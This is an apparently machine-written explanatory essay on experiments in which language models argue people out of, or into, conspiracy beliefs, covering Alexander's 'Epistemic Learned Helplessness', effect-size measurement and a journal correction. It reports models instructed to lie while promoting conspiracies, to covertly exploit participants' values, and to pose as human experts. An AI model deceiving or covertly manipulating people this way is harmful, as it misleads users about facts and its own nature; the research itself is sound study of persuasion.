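# What AI debunking and persuasion experiments imply for resisting AI arguments

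## The question, and how a persuasion experiment measures belief change

Since 2024, psychologists and political scientists have run a growing number of experiments on how much talking with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, changes a person's beliefs. In the best-known kind, the debunking dialogue, researchers instruct the model to argue a person out of a false or unsupported belief, usually a conspiracy theory, and record the person's confidence in it before and after. Others have used much the same procedure on political issues and moral judgments. Some researchers have also told the model to argue for the conspiracy theory, which they call bunking.

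People cite experiments that use the same method and come from largely the same researchers as proof both that we respond to good evidence and that a machine can talk us into things. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that a short chat lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth. They concluded that many believers will revise their views if given compelling enough evidence. This went against a good deal of psychology, which holds that such beliefs satisfy needs for control, certainty or uniqueness, so facts do little to change them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and six colleagues told models to argue for conspiracy theories and left them free to lie. Belief rose about as much, on average,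 as it fell when the models argued against the theories.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues give a reason to expect that a model would persuade better when arguing for the truth, since true claims have more and better support than false ones. They also give a reason to expect that it would not, since presenting many claims as facts may be enough to persuade people, and a model that can invent claims could do that just as well for a falsehood. For someone using a chatbot, the question is what to think when it makes an argument they cannot answer.

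### Alexander's case for staying put

The best-known defense of refusing to be persuaded by arguments, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2013), is older than these chatbots. It starts with a friend's complaint that job applicants lack the basic skill of believing arguments, because they hear a valid argument and still won't accept its conclusion. Alexander agreed at the time, but a few hours later he decided it would be a disaster if most people had this skill. He thinks he could out-argue the average high school dropout on almost any topic, from almost any side, until she could only say that his argument was coherent but still wrong. He thinks specialists who have spent their lives refining a case could do the same to him.

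Alexander had been through this with ancient history. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which struck him as obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, then the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, some almost as gifted as Velikovsky. All had what looked like overwhelming proof, but their theories excluded one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis and also of a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization or a meteor's tsunamis. Since most of these convincing arguments had to be wrong, his sense of being convinced was almost no evidence that a theory in this field was true, and he settled for believing the professors of archaeology.

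Alexander named this policy after learned helplessness, the psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failure to affect what happens. Someone who follows it may hear an argument out, admit that he can't fault it, and keep his opinion anyway. Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian action, after Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence: if a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, then its sounding convincing is no evidence either way, and one should stick with what one thought before. His argument depends entirely on that condition, and his grounds for it are mostly his own experience in two fields, pseudohistory and fringe medicine.

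He trusts his own reasoning on most matters and applies the policy only to carefully constructed arguments, of a kind known for deceiving people, in subjects he knows little about. For other people he would go much further. He thinks acting on every argument one can't answer is a bad idea for "99% of people, 99% of the time," and should be the last skill anyone learns, after all the skills that help to tell right ideas from wrong ones. Even the cleverest people he knows sometimes hold back. He has never heard a coherent refutation of Pascal's Mugging, the argument that you should hand your wallet to a stranger who promises an unimaginably large reward, since even a tiny chance of it outweighs the loss, but he has never met anyone who lives by it either.

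Alexander admits that the policy has a price. People who never learn it are likelier, in his view, to become terrorists or homeopaths, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is false. And deferring to the experts works only if the experts are worth it. *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book that attacks mainstream nutrition advice, terrified him because he couldn't tell whether he had found another Velikovsky or whether the establishment really was that wrong. (This passage is missing from Slate Star Codex's repost of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which Alexander edited slightly.)

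Readers objected in the comments. One, celandine13, thought it wasn't that hard to judge strange claims yourself. You could read the Wikipedia entry and one scholarly paper, and if the question still seemed open and interesting, read several more and ask experts. Another, Chris Hallquist, had followed the debate between evolutionists and creationists and found that it does become clear over time who is right. He also pointed out that believing one person's argument without looking further means trusting that they said nothing false and left out nothing relevant. Alexander replied that creationism is a special case, because the odds are heavily against it from the start and experts rebut it point by point, which real historians rarely do for pseudohistory. Both commenters had in mind a reader who goes away and checks, which someone in the middle of a chat has not done yet.

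Alexander worried about experts, politicians and scammers, who each have a limited repertoire. A language model has a much wider one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with random online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, at shifting opinions on social and political issues. The AI beat the experts. Whether being convinced by such an opponent is evidence that it is right depends on how often it convinces people when it is wrong, which an experiment can measure.

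### The standard experiment

Most studies of conspiracy beliefs follow the design of the 2024 study, which *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes in detail. An online participant describes in her own words a conspiracy theory she finds credible, then the evidence that led her to it. A language model condenses her answers into one sentence, called the focal belief. She rates that sentence on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).

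The researchers analyze only people who named an actual conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above. In the first of the two 2026 experiments, they excluded 1,828 of the 3,988 entrants, who had described no conspiracy belief, and 1,290 remained after all the other checks. The results therefore describe fairly attentive believers, since the checks also exclude people who answer carelessly.

Next, software randomly assigns each participant to a conversation about her focal belief or about something else. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, including in stubbornness, so a sizable difference between them afterwards must come from the conversation. In the 2024 study, the model received the participant's written reasons and her rating, and was instructed to persuade her that the theory was unsupported. The participant, who knew she was talking to an AI, exchanged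 three rounds of messages with it, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Immediately afterwards she rated the same sentence again, and the change between the two ratings is the main result.

Some teams measure belief again later to see whether the change has lasted. In 2024 Costello and colleagues asked for new ratings after 10 days and again after 2 months. Follow-up results can be biased because the people who answer may be the ones whom the chat impressed. The researchers therefore assumed that the 14 percent who did not complete the follow-up had returned to their original belief, and checked that an effect remained. They took the same precaution in 2026 with people who quit partway. In the second 2026 experiment, about 5 percent of the debunking group and 2 percent of the control group quit, and the researchers counted all of them as having kept their original belief.

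Asking people to rate their belief before and after a conversation is not enough without a control conversation, because ratings drift by themselves. Suppose a woman usually rates her belief in a theory at about 45, but one day rates it at 60. A study that accepts only ratings of 50 and above would admit her that day but not on a usual one, and her next rating would probably fall back toward 45 whatever anyone said to her. This is called regression to the mean, and without a control group it looks just like persuasion. Writing out one's reasons or answering the same question twice might also change a rating.

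People in the control group go through the same steps, but they chat with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. In the second 2026 experiment, their belief in their conspiracy theories fell by 1.4 points. Among people who had discussed their theory with the model, it fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, so the argument itself accounts for about 13 points. However, a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers want, could still affect only the debunking group, whose members have just been told at length that they are mistaken.

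Some experiments use other comparisons. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes how researchers gave one group a sheet of 15 facts instead of a chat, to see what conversation adds to information, after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues left the neutral chat out of their bunking experiments because earlier neutral chats had changed almost nothing. They randomly assigned people to a model arguing for their theory or one arguing against it. The gap between those two groups is still a sound measurement, but the size of either shift alone depends on the assumption that a neutral chat would have left belief unchanged.

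### One shift, three numbers

Suppose a group's average rating falls from 60 to 48. That is a drop of 12 points, or 20 percent of the starting value. Researchers calculate a standardized effect size by dividing the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 15, the effect is 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8, and if it is 24, the effect is 0.5. Papers label this number *d*, or *g* with a small correction for sample size. If a control group's average meanwhile falls from 60 to 58, only 10 of the 12 points can be attributed to the conversation, and the effect of 0.8 becomes 0.67.

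Percent change is the easiest of these to misread. The scale runs from 0 to 100, so a 20 percent drop can be mistaken for a 20-point drop. A fall in belief from 60 to 48, for example, is 20 percent but only 12 points. Percent change also depends on whether the question asks about belief or disbelief. The same shift is a rise in disbelief from 40 to 52, which is 30 percent.

Two results can even rank differently on the three measures. The debunking group in the second 2026 experiment moved 14.6 points, which is 18 percent of its starting belief, with a standardized effect of 0.88 net of the control group. The debunking group in the first bunking experiment moved less, 12.1 points, but this was 22 percent of its starting belief and a standardized effect of 1.06. Participants in the bunking experiments had picked theories they were unsure about, so their ratings started close together, around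 55, with a standard deviation of only about 11 points, judging from the published figures. Dividing by this small standard deviation makes the standardized effect larger.

The choice of standard deviation also changes the standardized effect. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points. The standard deviation of the ratings was 15.6 before the conversation, when the entry rule confined them to the upper half of the scale, and 24.6 afterwards. Costello and colleagues divide by the average of the two and report an effect of 0.54; dividing by the first alone would give 0.70. Standardized effects are still the usual way to compare such results with older ones that used other questionnaires. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, covers many priming exercises, which are short tasks meant to put people in a certain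 frame of mind. Most had small effects, though those that primed people to resist persuasion tactics reached 0.3 to 0.56.

These figures are all averages. An average drop of 12 points could mean that everyone's belief fell a little or that one person in five gave up the theory entirely, so researchers also count the people who cross the midpoint. In the second 2026 experiment, 23.1 percent of those who began above 50 ended below it after debating their theory, compared with 1.5 percent in the control group.

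### Three separate questions

Random assignment and a control group establish whether a belief changed, but not whether it moved toward the truth or whether the person was justified in changing it.

Researchers need to know the right answer to say whether a belief moved toward the truth, and for conspiracy theories they mostly do. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran their participants' theories through an automated fact-checker with access to the web, it rated 91 percent false and 2 percent true. Because a few conspiracies are real, a lower belief rating is not always more accurate. Political issues often have no agreed answer, but researchers can still check the claims a model makes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, checked 466,769 claims on 707 issues and found that where training and prompting methods made models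 more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. A model can also use false claims to support a true conclusion. In the first bunking experiment, which used a model without its usual safeguards, about 12 percent of the model's checkable claims were false even when it argued against the conspiracy theory, which was nearly always the correct position.

Justification is harder to measure, since it concerns how the person came to change their mind. In a debunking study, a man who believes whatever he heard last will move toward the truth, but the change isn't justified, because a model arguing for the theory would have moved him just as far the other way. A careful reader can be justified and still end up wrong, if good evidence happens to mislead her. Ratings on a slider don't show whether a change was justified, because that depends on how the person responds to bad arguments, or to the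 same model arguing the other side. Alexander says that in the fields that worry him, bad arguments work as well as good ones, whereas Costello, Pennycook and Rand took their 2024 result as a sign that people respond to the quality of the evidence.

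## Talking conspiracy believers out of their beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand guessed that earlier debunking had failed for two reasons. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, much of it wrong or misread, and can overwhelm a skeptic who has studied it less. Different believers are also convinced by different evidence, so a general article against the theory may not address what persuaded a particular reader. The researchers thought a language model could avoid both problems because it has information on nearly every theory and can answer whatever a person brings up.

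Believers' reasons vary a great deal. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, had more than a thousand believers write down their evidence, then used language models to sort it into separate claims. For the theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the makeup of the American population, 60 percent of the claims were each made by only one person. For the other five theories, the share was between 31 and 53 percent.

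### The 2024 experiments

In January 2024, Costello and colleagues recruited Americans from a paid online panel, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Of the 1,055 who finished the opening questions, 72 percent qualified as believers. The software assigned 60 percent of the believers to the debunking dialogue and the rest to an unrelated chat.

The debunker was GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest GPT-4 model, and it couldn't search the web. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists, so even three rounds gave people a lot to read.

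Belief in the focal theory fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, which had an unrelated chat. Relative to the starting rating, it fell by 21.4 percent in the debunking group and 1.0 percent in the control group. In the debunking group, 27.4 percent ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. The authors have since corrected the data behind these 2024 figures.

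A language model wrote the sentence that each person rated, so the result might have depended on its wording. To check, the researchers looked at 303 people whose theory closely matched an item in the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory, a standard questionnaire with fixed wording that participants completed before and after the chat. Belief in the matching items fell 12.0 points more than in the control group.

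The questionnaire lists 15 popular conspiracy theories, and reading it first may have led some people to claim a belief they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. In February and March 2024 the researchers therefore repeated the experiment without it, on 2,286 Americans. They also asked about conspiracy theories in more neutral terms and blocked pasting so that participants couldn't submit chatbot text. This time 65 percent qualified, and belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group. In a smaller run with Lucid, a survey supplier whose respondents tend to be less attentive, the gap was 11.0 points.

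The dialogues lowered belief in all but one of the twelve common types of conspiracy theory. The gap was 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for the COVID-19 pandemic, both topics on which people might be expected to resist changing their minds.

### Committed believers

If conspiracy theories satisfy psychological needs, the people most attached to them should be the hardest to persuade, and they did move less. Among participants who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview, the debunking and control groups differed by 5.8 points, less than half the overall difference. The margin of error runs from 0.3 to 11.4 points, so the true effect in this group could be close to zero. People in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, who endorsed virtually all 15 theories on the questionnaire, moved by 9.1 points.

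People who trusted AI or institutions more also changed their minds more. This is hard to interpret, because giving more weight to a trusted source is sensible if the source deserves the trust and a weakness if it doesn't. Even people with minimal trust in AI lowered their belief by an estimated 7 to 14 points, depending on their other characteristics.

All of these participants had signed up to take surveys for money. Costello and colleagues say they don't know whether the method would work on people who join conspiracy groups or go to their events. They also don't expect many entrenched believers to seek out a debunking chatbot, even if one could persuade them.

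### Two months later

The researchers surveyed the January participants again after 10 days, when 631 responded, and after two months, when 529 responded. Both times, average belief in the focal theory was within a point of its level right after the chat.

But by two months, about 32 percent of each group was missing. The missing members of the debunking group had begun with much the same beliefs as those who stayed, which is reassuring but doesn't show what they believed afterwards. Counting the missing as unchanged left a gap of 12.7 points between the groups, but Costello and colleagues put the missing at 14 percent in that check, less than half the dropout they report for the two-month survey. If 32 percent had returned to their original beliefs and everyone else had kept the full 16.8-point effect, the gap would have been about 11 points, still large by the standards of this research.

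The conversations also lowered belief in theories nobody had discussed. On the 15-item questionnaire, leaving out any item that matched the person's own theory, average belief fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group, which had an unrelated chat. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level. Most people disbelieved most of these items to begin with, which left little room for a drop. On the items a person had believed, ratings fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 points in the control group.

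Hearing why the moon landings were real teaches a participant nothing about the Kennedy assassination, so specific facts can't explain why belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. Costello and colleagues take this drop as a sign that people had thought hard about the arguments. The chat could also have left them warier of anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory, whatever the evidence for it.

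After debunking, participants also said they were more inclined to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promote their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory didn't clearly change, but few had been willing in the first place.

The researchers tried to observe a real action by asking GPT-4 Turbo to write a petition against each person's theory, which the person could then sign. But for someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, it wrote a petition calling for more government transparency about aliens. Crowd workers judged only 199 of 404 petitions to be against the theory, and the researchers dropped the measure.

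### What the model told people

Costello and colleagues tested whether the model had changed people's minds by making things up. They hired a professional fact-checker to rate all 128 claims the model made in a sample of conversations covering each of the eleven main groups of theories. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no political slant.

This is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on falsehoods, but the check was small. The sample came from more than a thousand debunking dialogues, and the researchers picked conversations representative of each group rather than drawing claims at random. Even if a random sample of 128 claims contained no false ones, about 2 percent of the model's claims could still be false. Rating claims one by one also can't show whether the model left out something important.

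The 1.2 percent of participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, did not lower their belief in it, a reassuring sign that the model didn't simply talk people out of everything.

The fact-check also doesn't show that the facts were what persuaded people. The debunking group got evidence, a polite tone, long answers and close attention to their own views all at once. Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they couldn't separate the effects of these. Costello's later experiments with colleagues, reported in *Just the Facts*, varied them one at a time.

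### The correction

The participant counts in the 2024 manuscript don't quite match. The abstract gives 2,190, but the methods section gives 774 for the January experiment and 1,553 for the repeat, a total of 2,327. In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an editorial expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal looks into it.

Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults. The authors' analysis did not apply the screening criteria described in the article, and an error in the code that merged their files added rows to the public dataset that were spliced together from other data. The authors sent the journal a corrected analysis, redone from the raw data, and said its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating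 that analysis when Phelan wrote.

In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello said he was glad someone had raised the issues and said no finding or conclusion would change. He declined to give details during the review. The study had won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, an award from the association that publishes *Science*, that February.

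On 29 September 2026 the authors posted corrected data in their public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the corrected version, 748 people passed the screening in the January experiment and 1,346 in the repeat, a total of 2,094. The main analyses now use the 2,044 of them who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The January experiment has 26 fewer people than the manuscript's methods section reported, and the repeat has 207 fewer, a drop of about 13 percent. The revised abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20 percent and that the reduction lasted two months. The authors kept the simple regression that their original code had used for the headline results, so the changes come mainly from who is in the sample.

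Uneven screening would not by itself open a gap of more than 10 points between two groups formed at random. The manuscript's screening rules concern what people wrote or rated before the conversation, such as whether they had described a real conspiracy theory, so applying them unevenly would change which people the result describes. The spliced rows are more worrying because they mix up the data after the fact, but the researchers say they have removed them. All of this relies on the researchers' own reanalysis, so independent evidence matters more here than it normally would.

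There is little independent replication of the original study. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The article gives no sample sizes or effects, so this is weaker evidence than a published replication, though Nyhan has no stake in the original study. He also argued that journals should rerun a paper's analysis from the authors' data and code before accepting it, which might have caught the original study's errors two years earlier.

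Some evidence also comes from people who sought out the chatbot themselves. When the study appeared, Costello and colleagues opened a public version at debunkbot.com, which drew over 30,000 visitors in about four months. Dollman (2025) got the data from Costello and calculated in *Debunkbot Analysis* that 61 percent of the people he analyzed became less certain of their theory, 17 percent became more certain and 23 percent didn't change.

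Dollman presents this as a replication but notes that it had no random assignment. It also had no control group, so some of the movement could be ordinary drift that would have shown up after an unrelated chat too. The sample was also odd. Most visitors left before finishing, and about a third of those who finished kept their data private. Of the rest, 68 percent leaned Democratic, and more had a doctorate than had stopped at high school. The most common pattern, at 9 percent, was to start and end at 100. Dollman suspects that some visitors were trolling, and notes that the slider started at 50, so anyone who just clicked through would count as an unmoved 50.

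Dollman also tried the chatbot on the view that ketogenic diets, which are very low in carbohydrates, have health benefits beyond reducing calories. This wasn't a conspiracy theory, and he rated it at 55, slightly better than even odds. The researchers had instructed the model to lower belief, and it argued against him regardless of how plausible the view was or how tentatively he held it. He suggested a chatbot that would instead try to bring a person's confidence into line with the evidence, whether that meant raising or lowering it.

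### Antisemitic theories

Two further papers, with three experiments in total, tested the method on beliefs that might be harder to change because they are tied to prejudice or partisanship. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored both, so neither is an independent check on their earlier work.

In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues asked 2,432 American adults about six antisemitic conspiracy theories, including claims that a secretive group with Jewish influence controls governments and the media and that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable. Half rated at least one theory above 50, and these 1,224 people went on to the experiment. They each described the theory they believed most in their own words and explained why they believed it.

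Participants in one group then discussed their theories with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that the researchers had told to focus on facts and not to scold. A control group talked with the same model about working from home. The remaining participants had the same chat as the control group, then read a message saying that an AI had examined their belief and judged it to be a conspiracy theory, and that such theories are dangerous. This message tested for demand effects, since it made clear which answer the researchers would prefer but gave no reason to change one's mind.

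Belief fell by 13.1 points more after debunking than after the plain control chat, and by 9.3 points more than after the warning message. The warning therefore lowered belief by roughly 4 points more than the control chat did, without any argument. Rabb and colleagues conclude that demand effects can't explain their result. The comparison rules out much of that explanation but may not rule out all of it, since someone who has just been through several rounds of argument is probably under more pressure to give ground than someone who has read one short message.

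The effect was weaker among the quarter of participants with the strongest antisemitic beliefs. Debunking did not detectably change how favorably participants saw Jews on average, though many already had a good opinion of them. Among the 266 who started below 50 on the favorability scale, favorability rose by 7.3 points compared with the control group.

Rabb and colleagues contacted all participants again after about five weeks, and 896 of the 1,224 responded. The debunking group's belief had fallen from 82.3 before the chat to 67.4 right after it, and was 70.3 at follow-up. These ratings alone understate the decay, because the control group's ratings also fell over those weeks, as one would expect from regression to the mean. The researchers therefore estimated how well each person's immediate change predicted the change remaining at follow-up. By this measure, 49 percent of the original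 effect remained. Costello and colleagues had detected no loss after two months, so either antisemitic beliefs recover faster or the two ways of measuring persistence give different results.

### The 2020 election

The effects were much smaller among people who think that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues ran two studies before the 2024 election, with 1,170 and 598 participants. About 87 percent had voted for Donald Trump in 2020, and their average age was 56. Participants rated how likely it was that fraud had changed the outcome and, separately, how confident they were in a summary of their own account of the election.

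Some participants talked with a model that responded to their own reasons. In the larger study, others talked with a model that had learned what they valued and was told to use those values in its arguments without revealing that it knew them. A third version, which the researchers called an adversarial statement, rejected the fraud claim but was told not to use counterevidence or reasoning. Only the smaller study had a neutral control group, which debated cats and dogs.

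Compared with the neutral chat, the dialogue that addressed people's reasons produced a 2.8-point drop in belief that fraud changed the outcome and a 3.1-point drop in confidence in their own account. The adversarial statement produced a similar 3.3-point drop in belief about the outcome but did not change people's confidence in their own account. This might mean that flat contradiction can change people's survey answers without changing the account behind them. In another analysis, though, the adversarial statement's effect on belief about the outcome shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero, so the comparison is uncertain.

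In the larger study, the dialogue based on people's reasons did 2.5 points better than the adversarial statement. The dialogue that covertly appealed to their values did 2.0 points better, which was not statistically significant. More people also quit the persuasive dialogues. In the version with a chat window, 15 percent dropped out of the conversation about their reasons, compared with 7 percent for the adversarial statement. If the people who left were the ones the conversation had annoyed, the measured effect is too large.

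These changes are much smaller than the 10.6 points that Costello and colleagues measured on the same subject. Costello's participants brought up election fraud themselves when asked for any theory they found compelling. Hopkins and colleagues recruited people who held this one belief, and most were older supporters of a candidate who was running again on that claim. The recruitment method, the makeup of the sample and the timing, in the middle of a campaign, could each have contributed to the gap.

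### Compared with debunking without AI

Earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs used written rebuttals, warnings given before people met a theory, and the priming exercises described above. A 2024 meta-analysis by the psychologist Stasielowicz pooled 273 estimates from many studies and found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Costello and colleagues cite this figure to show that past success was modest. Their own standardized effects were 1.15 in January 2024, 0.79 in the repeat and 0.53 in the run with Lucid, while Rabb and colleagues got 0.64.

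The comparison makes the AI look better than it should. Part of the difference arises because a study that admits only people who rate their belief at 50 or above has a narrower spread of ratings, which makes its standardized effect larger. The older studies were also often designed for other purposes. In some, researchers presented a conspiracy theory and then rebutted it, or tried to build resistance in advance. In others, they argued against a theory to crowd workers who may never have believed it, and someone who rates a theory at 10 can't come down by 15 points. Costello and colleagues point out that refuting a belief people already hold is a different task, with little earlier evidence of success to compare against.

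Even so, a gap of 11 to 17 points among people who had chosen their own theory is large, and the older research gave no reason to expect it. The results of the election studies are closer to the older findings. The strongest effect that Hopkins and colleagues report on people's confidence in their own account is 0.24 standard deviations, compared with the neutral chat.

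## Which part of the conversation changes the belief

The 2024 dialogues combined facts, attention to the believer's own reasons, courtesy and several minutes of thinking, so Costello and colleagues could only suspect that the facts mattered most. To find out which part changes the belief, researchers have to remove or alter each one separately.

The result affects how much people should trust such a conversation. If they change their minds because the machine seems authoritative, or because stopping to think weakens any belief, then the change has little to do with whether the model is right.

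### Taking the facts out

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested eight versions of the debunking dialogue with GPT-4 on about 1,300 believers. In one, they told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and in another they asked participants to debate it, either of which might have put people on guard. They also had the model offer factual information without otherwise trying to persuade, and had it keep its explanations short. Belief fell in every version except the one in which they told the model to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

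The explanation that facts change the belief rests mainly on this result. In the failed version, the model had the same goal and could still be friendly, appeal to people's feelings or urge them to think again, but it had no measurable effect.

The experiment divided 1,300 people among eight versions, leaving roughly 160 for each. If individual changes in belief vary with a standard deviation of about 17 points, as they did in a study of health conspiracies discussed below, two groups of 160 would have to differ by nearly 4 points before anyone could rule out chance. Belief fell by about 11 points overall, so the experiment was large enough to show that evidence matters a great deal, but it could easily have missed a modest effect of tone, length or framing.

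Costello and colleagues also classified the tactics the model used, and found that only reasoning-based ones accounted for a significant part of the change. This is weaker evidence, because the study did not assign tactics at random, and the model may have reasoned more with people who were already open to reasons. The great majority of participants who felt persuaded credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. But most people would like to think that good reasons changed their minds, and might say so even if something else had.

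People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own views, changed their beliefs more. This result is consistent with participants weighing the evidence, but also with open-minded people being more easily swayed by anything that resembles evidence.

### Who seems to be talking

An AI might also persuade because people think it is impartial, or because backing down in front of a machine is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, where GPT-4o argued with 955 people for two rounds each. They introduced it to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert," without saying whether the expert was human. They also had it write either in its usual style or like a person chatting. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

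Of the 955 participants, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory. The other 449 had not named one, so the researchers asked them for another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points and the others by 5. Everyone got a debunking conversation, so part of each drop may be ordinary drift, but drift should affect both kinds of belief equally, so the comparison between them should still be sound.

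The disguise only partly worked. In comments at the end, 45 percent of the expert group indicated that they thought their partner was human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people quit the expert version than the AI version (47.5 percent against 42.7 percent), but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who quit had changed their mind.

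Boissin and colleagues also calculated that their data were about 518,000 times more probable under a model in which label and style had no effect than under one with six extra terms for label, style and their combinations. Every unneeded term counts against the larger model, so this result is less decisive than it sounds and doesn't rule out a small effect of the label alone.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected a chatbot to be more persuasive when people knew it was an AI, because they would feel less pressured and less afraid of losing face. They recruited American and British adults with negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each person believed. Of the 554 people they analyzed, 185 knew they were talking to an AI. Another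 182 thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers used delays, spelling mistakes and office hours to make this believable. The remaining 187 chatted about the fire department.

Belief fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and 12.9 points under the human label, and rose by 0.8 points in the control group. People who thought they were talking to a human rated their partner as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom, the opposite of what the researchers predicted.

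The human label's advantage may be smaller than the measured 5.9 points. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and they acknowledge that the 182 who remained may have been more gullible. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average drop in belief under the human label would have been about 8.8 points, less than 2 points larger than under the AI label. If their belief had dropped as much as the AI-label group's, the gap would have been about 4 points.

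In a statistical analysis, the higher neutrality ratings accounted for nearly two thirds of the gap between the labels. But participants gave those ratings after the conversation, and they may have rated their partner as neutral because it had convinced them.

Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found a difference and Boissin and colleagues didn't. People may care more about who is advising them when the subject is their health, and the public may have grown warier of chatbots between the two studies. Belief fell under every label, and the AI label didn't help in either study, so deference to a machine doesn't seem to be why people change their minds.

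People care whether a source is fair. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. Participants who got the stronger of two treatments rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and their general trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10. Facts may account for most of the persuasion, but people give them less weight when they distrust the source.

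### Reflection without new facts

If thinking about a belief is enough to weaken it, researchers may wrongly attribute the change to the facts people were shown. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, built a chatbot that offered no facts. It used street epistemology, a way of talking to people about how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that route is, without arguing against the belief itself.

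In April 2024 the researchers surveyed 2,036 American adults. They gave three quarters of them a conspiracy theory to consider, choosing for each person one that he or she had rated at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, as close to 8 as possible. Some of these people talked to the chatbot, which asked for their reasons and then for their doubts. Others wrote down their reservations without a chatbot, and others wrote down reasons for their belief. The remaining quarter wrote down their reservations about a statement on food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

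Average belief fell in all four groups by amounts that did not differ significantly, so the chatbot did not do significantly better than a text box. People's confidence in their beliefs about food fell about as much as their confidence in conspiracy theories, so whatever lowered the ratings did not depend on the belief being a conspiracy theory, or even false. Meyer and colleagues point out that someone could use the same technique to weaken true beliefs.

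Meyer and colleagues had no group that rated a statement twice with nothing in between. They chose statements that people had rated high, so some of the drop could be regression to the mean, which would also explain why the drop was so similar across tasks. Ratings barely drifted in the control groups of the debunking experiments, but those participants had described a theory and written out their evidence for it before they first rated it. In Meyer and colleagues' study, people rated ready-made statements first and did their thinking afterwards, so their first ratings may have been noisier. On the other hand, any real effect of writing out one's reasons would show up in these results, while the standard debunking design can't measure it because the writing comes before the first rating.

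None of the tasks changed the beliefs of the most conspiracy-minded third of the sample, or of people who said it was extremely important that their view be accurate. The researchers suspect that the second group's answers about accuracy reflected how sure they were of their view.

A better reason to doubt that facts are essential comes from an experiment run in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, when little was known about what had happened. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (789 American adults), people who held conspiratorial views about the shooting talked with a model for five turns. Costello (2025) wrote in posts about the study that the model encouraged caution and critical thinking instead of citing facts, and that this still reduced belief.

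This seems to contradict the version in *Just the Facts* where persuasion without counterevidence failed. The two results can fit together, though confirming that would take a direct comparison. Pointing out that nobody has solid information yet gives a believer a reason to think her own evidence is thin, even though it adds no new fact about the shooting. That argument isn't available for an old theory such as a faked moon landing, because the evidence has been in for decades and the believer needs to hear what it shows.

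### A small study that found no change

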